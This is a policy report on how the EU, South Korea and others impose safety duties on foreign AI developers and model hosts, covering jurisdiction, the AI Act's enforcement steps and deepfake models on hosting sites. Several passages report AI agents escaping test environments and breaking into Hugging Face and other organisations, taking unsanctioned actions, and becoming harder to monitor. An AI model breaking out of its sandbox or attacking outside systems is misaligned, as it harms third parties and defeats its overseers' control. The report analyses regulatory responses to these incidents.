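# Safety requirements for foreign AI developers and hosts: legal reach, American opposition and other ways to enforce

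## Who builds, hosts and uses an AI model, and where the law can reach them

Safety requirements for AI are legal duties on companies to test a model before release, restrict what it will do, report accidents and keep a person in charge of important decisions. A government can impose these duties on domestic companies through ordinary regulation, but most governments have no leading AI developer at home. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and are built into other companies' products, come mostly from the United States and China. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, attributes 64.5 per cent of 2024's "notable" models to American developers and 24.2 per cent to Chinese developers. A small number of these models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions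 of people. Governments elsewhere must therefore regulate companies that they "cannot license or tax" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

Suppose a company in California trains a model, and a cloud company runs it on servers in Singapore. A software firm in Canada uses the model to build a product that summarises patient records and suggests diagnoses, and a hospital in Chile buys the product. Arrangements like this are ordinary. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot made in much the same way, with one organisation supplying the model, another hosting it and a third adding safeguards and specialist knowledge.

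### From training to use

The developer is the company that chooses the training data, trains the model and then adjusts its behaviour with further training. Some safety measures are possible only at this stage, because only the developer has the training data and controls access to the model before release. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats or the ability to generate sexual images of children. The developer can also test the model for dangerous capabilities before release, or let someone else test it. It knows what went wrong during training and how the model scored on internal tests, and usually publishes only part of this. A regulator cannot rebuild the model to check, since training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A Chilean official can query the released model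 as any customer can, but the training records and the engineers are in California.

A host stores model files for download, or runs models for others on its own computers. It controls access and can remove a model, cut off a customer, keep records of use and check who its customers are. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines an earlier proposal that governments use cloud companies as record-keepers and enforcers, and finds it harder to apply to finished models than to training. A training run has one large, identifiable customer who commits to a long job, whereas a finished model receives many small requests, many from other programs, and nobody has yet worked out how to check customers in that setting. In the example, the machines stand in Singapore, where Singapore's police and courts have authority but Chile's do not. If the model were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download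 its trained parameters, the hospital might run a copy on its own computers, and the host could not withdraw that copy.

The Canadian firm decides what the product is for. It connects the model to patient records, adds filters and may fine-tune the model (train it further on medical text). It is best placed to test the complete product on medical cases before sale. Fine-tuning also makes it harder to decide who is to blame for harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with the product liability rule that a component's maker is liable only if the component was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in the fitting. That rule depends on telling the component from the product, which is often impossible after fine-tuning. A court would then have to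 establish how each modification changed the model's behaviour, which would be slow and expensive.

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It chooses the supplier, negotiates the contract, and decides which patient data the system receives and whether a doctor must approve each suggestion. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, holds the deployer primarily responsible for privacy, because it alone has a direct and continuing relationship with the people whose data it handles. That view reflects one person's experience, and it applies better to everyday errors than to dangers a hospital has no means of detecting. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically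 unsafe or ambiguous answers. A doctor at the bedside, the user in this chain, can catch such an answer and refuse to act on it, which an engineer in California cannot do. Chilean law can also fully reach the hospital, because its building, licence, staff and bank account are all in Chile.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no party sees the whole chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes treating the system as a stack of layers and holding liable whoever controls the layer that failed. On this view, a document naming the hospital as the system's owner would not make it answerable for layers it cannot control. This is fair to the hospital, but it makes enforcement hard for the Chilean regulator when the fault lies in training, because the party that controls training is in California and the hospital within the regulator's reach could not have prevented the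 fault.

### Why many proposals aim at the developer

Training determines much of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits the result. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety training, but people may then generate it anywhere the model is available. A single application also shows little of what the model can do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records would have no occasion to discover this behaviour. Placing one duty on the developer is also efficient, because it covers every product built on the model, while a fault left in the model spreads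 to all of them.

Wang and colleagues dispute much of this. They argue that a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a rule about the model has to ignore the details that make particular uses risky. Writing children's stories, drafting contracts and suggesting diagnoses raise different concerns, and often the only features they share are technical ones, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Rules based on those features are broad and shallow. The law also does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and consequences first. They would tie rules to a model's technical properties only where regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They do not excuse developers, who are few, have great market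 power and keep control over what they release.

Ansari points out that developers and their customers can now get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer, sampling many answers, or running it in software that gives it tools. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training might need only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, if the model does more computation when it is used. Duties that apply only to large training runs would not cover a model that gained the capability this way.

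These objections are stronger against making the developer the sole target than against giving it some duties. Rules on product testing and medical supervision probably do more to protect against a wrong diagnosis than any rule about the model. But a rule addressed to a Chilean hospital does nothing to stop someone from getting a model's help with a biological weapon, since that person need not have any contact with the hospital. Wang and colleagues' own exception seems to cover that case.

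### On what grounds a state may make rules

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful authority over people, companies and events. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, divides it into three powers: to make rules, to judge whether someone has broken them, and to impose the consequences by force. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists five recognised grounds for the power to make rules. The two most relevant here are territory and nationality. The other three, which matter little here, are injury to a state's citizens abroad, threats to its vital interests, and crimes such as piracy that concern all states. States have extended the territorial ground to cover both access to their markets and conduct abroad that has effects inside their borders.

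Chile has authority over the hospital, its doctors and any computers in the country because they are within its territory. Territorial authority can also cover an act that takes place only partly in a country. For example, when a fraudster in one country deceives a victim in another by post, both countries may claim jurisdiction over the offence.

Nationality gives a state authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. This favours the United States, which may regulate the Californian developer's conduct anywhere in the world. States differ on whether a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated, where it has its seat or where its owners are. The United States has applied its sanctions law to foreign subsidiaries of American firms, over the protests of other governments. If the host in Singapore were such a subsidiary, it might have to comply with American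 law as well as Singapore's.

The effects ground covers conduct abroad that causes harm at home. Its classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute over a collision at sea because the injury had occurred on the Turkish ship. American lawyers accept the principle. The American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law, reproduced on the open casebook site H2O, recognises authority over conduct with "a substantial effect" within a state's territory. The dispute is over how far the principle extends. Physical injury, as in *Lotus*, is the easy case, while economic harm and online information can affect almost every country at once. European governments once protested when the United States applied its competition law to foreign companies on this ground, but the European Community later applied its own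 competition law in much the same way. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, adds that, in fairness, people should be able to foresee whose law applies to them. A developer that sells directly to Chilean hospitals can foresee that Chilean law will apply, but one whose model arrives inside a Canadian product has a better excuse for not foreseeing Canadian law.

A state can avoid part of that problem by regulating access to its market, because the company has chosen to sell there. Ryngaert calls this a territorial "hook": the state regulates the import of a product or the supply of a service on its own soil, and so influences what happens abroad. The European Union has used it for personal data and timber, and the United States for goods made with forced labour. The EU AI Act uses it too, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the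 EU market, wherever the company is established. Laws in the developer's own state also use it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that California's AI laws apply based on the user's location, not the company's, and that one of them covers systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. Ryngaert records the objection that the technique lets rich countries with large markets impose their preferences on poorer ones. Protest has still been milder than one might expect, perhaps because many of these rules serve aims that other states share.

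On these grounds, Chile could lawfully require safety tests from any developer whose model is sold to its hospitals. The case is strongest if the developer sells the model there itself and weaker if intermediaries do.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

The *Lotus* court gave states wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, but little freedom to enforce them there. Without permission, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Chilean inspectors therefore may not enter the data centre in Singapore or seize training records in California without consent. Ryngaert warns that rules for conduct abroad can go unenforced unless the other state cooperates. That state's courts may not help either, because, as Oxman observes, courts rarely apply another country's administrative or criminal law.

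What a regulator can do therefore depends heavily on what the company keeps in the country. If the developer had an office in Santiago, officials could inspect it, question the staff and freeze the company's bank account if it ignored a fine. If the company needed a licence to operate, they could threaten to withdraw it. They might even order the office to hand over documents stored in California. The United States and European countries increasingly issue or plan such orders for digital data, though Ryngaert considers their standing in international law unsettled. Without an office, account or licence in Chile, the developer can ignore the letter. Chile can still tell the hospital to stop using the product. That protects patients from this product, but it doesn't let the regulator examine the training data or affect anyone else's use of the same model.

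A rule that nobody can enforce may still have consequences. Some companies will follow it to keep their customers. Other governments may object before anyone tries to apply it because, according to Oxman, simply passing a law implies a threat to enforce it. American opposition to foreign AI rules often begins at that stage.

### Harm that crosses borders

Bengio and colleagues treat the gap between where companies build AI and where it does harm as a separate governance problem. Without strong coordination, they write, states find it harder to deal with harm from abroad, differences in their capacity to govern, and incompatible national standards that split markets or weaken safety measures. They also point to regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to escape stricter rules. The host in the example could do this easily. If Singapore demanded strict customer checks, the cloud company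 could move the model to servers in another country, and the hospital in Chile might never notice. Moving a frontier developer, with its staff and data centres, would be much harder. It would be easier for the developer to arrange its business so that a law does not apply. Wang and colleagues cite research arguing that companies are likely to exploit the geographical limits of the EU AI Act in this way while still serving European customers.

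Coordination also has drawbacks, which Bengio and colleagues list alongside its benefits without recommending any policy. It limits national sovereignty. It also reduces the variety of approaches governments try, which matters when nobody yet knows which rules work. Negotiations between countries with different priorities can drag on while the models change from month to month. A common framework may also leave a state less room to fit the rules to its own economy and institutions. How much these drawbacks matter depends on what a state could achieve alone. Chile would give up little by accepting a shared rule on how developers must test their models, since its own rule would be hard to enforce in California. A bloc with a market that developers are reluctant to lose has more to give up.

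## How the European Union and South Korea bind developers based abroad

The European Union and South Korea both have laws that place safety duties on AI developers with no premises on their territory. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much the stricter of the two. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. South Korea's Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to foreign companies in a similar way, but its requirements are lighter and its fines are far smaller.

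### When a model is on the EU market

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider, the company that develops a model (or pays another to develop it) and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2 applies the Act to providers wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, so an American company that offers Europeans a free chatbot falls under the Act.

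In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it would apply these definitions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language. The Commission considers that a developer places such a model on the market if it offers the model for download from a public repository, sells access through a programming interface or cloud service, or builds the model into a chatbot or phone app that people in the EU can use. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could take a narrower view.

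The guidelines also cover models that reach the EU through intermediaries. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example were in Portugal instead of Chile. The Californian developer supplies its model to the Canadian software firm, which sells the finished product to the hospital. The developer has never dealt with a European customer, but the guidelines still treat it as the model's provider because the model has reached the EU inside the product. To avoid this, the developer must exclude the EU clearly and unequivocally, for example with licence terms that forbid the use of its model in products meant for the EU market. If the Canadian firm then sells to the hospital anyway, it becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

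This rule stops a developer's exclusion clause from leaving a model with no responsible party. But it moves the duties to a firm that did not train the model and has no records of the training, so it is hard to see how that firm could comply. The rule would probably lead the Canadian firm to choose another model for its European customers. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can also become a provider, but only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Few firms outside the frontier developers could afford that much computing power for a leading model.

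### What the provider must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, such as the Canadian firm. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence must still meet the copyright and summary requirements, but they need not provide the documentation or explanations unless the model carries systemic risk.

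A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm established in the EU. Article 54 requires a written mandate before the model goes on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks the Act, the representative must give up the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has someone in the EU to write to, which Chile lacked in the earlier example. However, the Act's fines fall on the provider, so appointing a representative does not give the Commission any assets to collect a fine from if the provider has none in the EU.

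The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the Commission's announcement of the new powers, reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the risks include AI-assisted hacking, people losing control of a model, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common approximation, which the Commission's guidelines accept, is that the number of operations equals six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). By this estimate, training a model with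 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the training data raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities warrant it. That power partly addresses Ansari's objection that a count of training operations doesn't capture the ability models can gain from extra computation during use. But the AI Office would first have to notice the model, since developers have no duty to report models below the threshold.

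Article 55 sets duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate each model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from the model's development. They must also record serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against intrusion. They do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

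### The Code of Practice

Phrases such as "assess and reduce systemic risks" don't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives detailed guidance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Other companies must find another adequate way to show compliance and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

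The Code is more specific than the Act on incident reporting and outside evaluation. It sets deadlines for first reporting a serious incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. It also calls for independent external evaluation of the most advanced models, with some exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing and does not specify that an outsider must do it. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough, and the Commission would have to show why it was not.

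Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), citing the Commission's list, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Amazon and IBM also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list when the Commission first published it that August.

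Companies' earlier complaints did not reliably predict whether they would sign. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported in early July that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had both called the Code unworkable, and that Mistral had joined more than 45 companies asking for a two-year delay to the Act. Google and Mistral signed the Code within weeks, while Meta refused. The Act's duties would apply to all three whether or not they signed, and the Code gave signatories a known way to comply, so refusing would have spared Google and Mistral little. Whether signatories then apply the Code's measures to their models worldwide depends on their costs and incentives, which this report discusses later.

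Signing also does not prove that a developer keeps its commitments. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in March that an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data. At that point the Commission could ask for the information but could not force providers to hand it over.

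### From a request to a fine

The European Commission's formal powers form a sequence, but informal talks come first. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The Commission's first formal step is to request information under Article 91. It can demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

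If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The provider must then give access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Act's recitals allow independent experts to carry out these evaluations for the AI Office (European Union, 2024). The Office would probably need them, because only 40 of its staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

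Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, and to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also order the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, though a recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

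Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine. The Commission need not go through every earlier enforcement step before fining a provider. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing an information request is itself an offence, so a company that ignored the first request could be fined without any evaluation of its model.

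The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum is €1.8 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, and it is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. A developer with sales of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of them. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, a developer cannot lower the maximum by selling little in Europe.

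Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates Alphabet's maximum fine at over €9 billion. It also notes that the 3 per cent cap is lower than the 4 per cent under the EU's data protection law and the 6 per cent under its law on online platforms. The full 3 per cent also applies when providers of general-purpose models ignore requests, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq that compares this provision with Article 99. Lawfare gives a lower cap, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access to a model, but that figure comes from Article 99 and applies to companies that mislead regulators about AI systems.

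### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after receiving them. Two lawyers give this date, Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests. The later date may come from a post that Virkkunen published on LinkedIn that weekend. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September and said there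 were more than thirty recipients.

The letters covered safety and copyright. One group of companies had to explain how they secured their models, whether outsiders had evaluated the models and how they monitored them after release. The other group, which had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks, had to account for that data and their compliance with copyright law. According to Mondaq, the copyright group alone included more than thirty companies. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen puts the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright and training data, which fits the spokesperson's total better.

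The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them. Wright adds Google DeepMind. The absence of a letter is weak evidence about a company's compliance. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

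In this case the Commission wrote to developers on three continents, including Chinese companies, which is relevant to the common American complaint that EU technology law singles out American firms. It later sent more pointed questions only to two American companies, though both had disclosed attacks on outside organisations.

### How the Commission learned about escaped models

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. The incidents were an early test of Article 55's reporting duty, in the weeks before the Commission could punish breaches.

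Accounts differ on how the Commission found out. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reported his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had reported privately before the news became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Virkkunen's later account is consistent with both. She told reporters in Lisbon in November that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

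As that last remark suggests, a reporting law can punish a developer for hiding an incident but cannot make the developer report one it has not detected. A regulator would therefore need to inspect the developer's monitoring, and the August questions covered how companies monitored models already on the market.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents themselves, on Friday 6 November according to Virkkunen. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, by the Commission's account, the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, dates the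 questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's dated statement is better evidence, and the October date may come from confusion with the earlier requests, which she discussed publicly that month.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies. It had not yet announced a formal investigation or fined any developer under the model rules.

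Any such case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that an escape during testing falls outside the Act, whatever damage it does. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

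The text gives some support to both sides. The exclusion has no stated exception for accidents, and a company does not obviously place a model on the market by losing control of it. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from the development of their models, and that requirement would have very little effect if the law did not apply before release. Because the exclusion covers only activity before release, the Commission's argument is easiest to make for a model that was already on sale in the EU when the developer ran the test, and hardest for one that the developer has never sold. OpenAI's incident seems to have involved both kinds, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If a court accepted the lawyers' reading in full, the Commission could not act on some of the most capable models until their developers chose to sell them.

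Some critics want the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter signed by several European civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories urge EU leaders to use every enforcement step, from evaluation to fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The August and November letters do not meet that objection, because they asked the companies to describe their own conduct. An evaluation under Article 92 would begin to address it, since the AI Office or its experts could test the model directly.

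### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its Framework Act on artificial intelligence in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This writes the effects ground of jurisdiction into the statute and avoids the questions that arise under EU law about when a company has placed a model on the market.

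The statute's safety duties, in Article 32, apply to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. The government sets this threshold by decree, so it can change it without returning to the Assembly. The decree puts it at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and adds criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is. By the approximation used above, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach that threshold. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

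In the EU, Article 54 applies to small foreign developers as well as large ones, unless they release open-source models without systemic risk. South Korea requires only larger companies to have a domestic representative. Under Article 36 and the decree, a foreign company without a Korean address must appoint one if its total annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won, or it averages a million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry and helps with other duties under the Act. If the representative breaks the law in doing so, the Act treats the breach as the foreign company's own. The thresholds spare small developers the cost of an agent in a country where they have few customers, but they also mean that a capable model from a small company could reach Korean users without any representative in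 the country.

The EU and South Korea differ more in their penalties. The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, less than €20,000. The EU's cap for a company with a turnover of €60 billion is roughly 100,000 times as high. The Korean fine applies only to companies that fail to tell users about certain AI products, fail to appoint a representative, or disobey an order from the ministry to stop or correct a breach. A developer that neglected its safety duties, such as assessing risks, could therefore be fined for this only if it then disobeyed such an order. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and during that time to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

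A fine of that size cannot deter a frontier developer. The Act may still work in other ways, since a company that wants Korean government contracts or business customers has reason not to openly violate a ministry order. The Act also gives the ministry a legal basis for asking questions, but it is much weaker than the EU's law for checking whether the answers are true. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, treating model evaluation separately from risk assessment. They found that only the EU places a binding duty to evaluate on the developer itself.

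## What can be required of those who host models

The EU and Korean laws place most of their duties on developers. Those duties are hard to enforce when the developer is a person who fine-tuned an image model and posted it under a false name, or a company with no assets in the country. A host is usually easier to find, because it runs a public website or bills its customers. The requirements a regulator can usefully place on a host depend on whether it distributes model files, runs models for customers, or builds a model into a service that the public already uses.

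### What each kind of host can see and do

Hugging Face, Civitai and the Chinese site ModelScope distribute model files. These sites can see who uploaded a file, how the uploader described it and how many people downloaded it. They can screen uploads, remove files, ban uploaders, or "gate" a file by making people identify themselves before downloading it. They cannot see what anyone does with a file after downloading it. Models are also harder to screen than photographs, because the site may have to run a model to find out what it produces. Many of the files are adapters, small add-ons that do nothing on their own but make an existing image model produce a particular face or style. GitHub mostly distributes software. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of image models advertised for purposes that hosting sites restrict, found 1,102 GitHub projects that used such models but only six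 that stored the model files.

Amazon, Google and other cloud companies run models on their own machines. Every request passes through those machines, so the company can identify the customer, limit the number of requests, filter the answers and cut off access. Its contracts determine how far back it can look. According to Ansari, Google normally keeps its abuse-detection records for 90 days. OpenAI, which runs its own models for customers, keeps such records for 30 days but lets approved customers opt out. A cloud company can also add its own checks to the developer's. Google checks for suspected child abuse images in the pictures its customers send to Anthropic's models, separately from Anthropic's own filters.

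A consumer platform with a built-in model can see more of how the model is used than other hosts can. X can see what a user asks its chatbot, Grok, to draw, the picture that results and where the user posts it. It can refuse the request, delete the post, suspend the user or switch off image generation in one country.

### Hosting law in the EU and the UK

The EU's main law for hosts is the Digital Services Act, which covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the host is based. A host is not liable for illegal material users store if it does not know about the material and removes it quickly once it does. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal material, but governments may not require them to monitor everything they store. A model site therefore has to act on well-founded complaints but need not check every upload. A host outside the EU must appoint a legal representative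 there, whom regulators can hold liable for the host's breaches. By contrast, the AI Act's fines under its rules for general-purpose models fall only on the provider.

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X. These platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Civitai had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors worldwide in November 2024, so these duties would not have applied to it.

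The AI Act adds few duties for companies that only host models. The provider's duties stay with the developer and do not pass to a site that stores the model. Besides its lighter rules for open general-purpose models, the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, subject to its disclosure and labelling rules, or prohibited outright. The maker of an open image generator can therefore avoid many of the Act's duties, but not the new ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes.

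In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to foreign sites where users share content, if the site targets the UK or has a significant number of users there. The site must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it, and a site that carries pornography must check its visitors' ages. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a site up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) records the criticism that the Act dealt with sharing sexual deepfakes but not with making them. Parliament made creating them an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Both laws concern images, and a model that could produce an illegal image is not itself an illegal image. A site can therefore find it much easier to identify its duties over the images it displays than over the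 model files it hosts.

### Harmful models on public sites

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford used Civitai's API to list all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Four-fifths were adapters, which a user could make in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer with as few as 20 photographs of the person. One user uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the uploaders posted only one.

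The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they counted models for making deepfakes rather than deepfakes themselves. The tags also don't show how many of the models were for sexual images. About 15 per cent were tagged "sexy" and fewer than 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw", but uploaders had a reason to avoid such words because Civitai's rules banned sexual depictions of real people.

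In a second exercise, Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. On Civitai, 18 per cent were made to depict a real person, against 4 per cent on Hugging Face. About 96 per cent of these models depicted women. The sites' rules may explain part of the gap. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it depicted. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its pages, but not models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images. Neither site seems to have searched hard for violations. Civitai did report blocking 400 attempts to upload models built to generate child abuse images, and the team found no models for photorealistic images of children.

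Those figures describe the sites as they were at the end of 2024. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Wang, Xu and Lin surveyed eight sites up to the end of May 2026. They searched for 99 keywords and had a language model classify each result based on its description. They counted 23,947 models, including separate versions and copies, advertised for a purpose that at least one site's rules prohibit or restrict.

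Three-quarters of the models in that total were for sexual or nude images, many of which are legal, and more than a third were for copyrighted characters. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person. All seven sites with published rules restrict such models. Another 1,105 advertised sexual content involving minors. The fall from 34,439 celebrity models is consistent with Civitai's ban having worked, but the two teams searched so differently that the comparison is weak evidence. A keyword search also misses models whose makers describe them innocently.

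### Removing a model that people have copied

When a site deletes a model, the copies that people have already downloaded still work, and anyone can upload one elsewhere. On 23 April 2025, Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day, many of its models appeared on an archive site that collects models from other sites and publishes no content rules. By May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin had found 997 models in that archive that Civitai had removed, about 12 per cent of the 8,318 they identified there.

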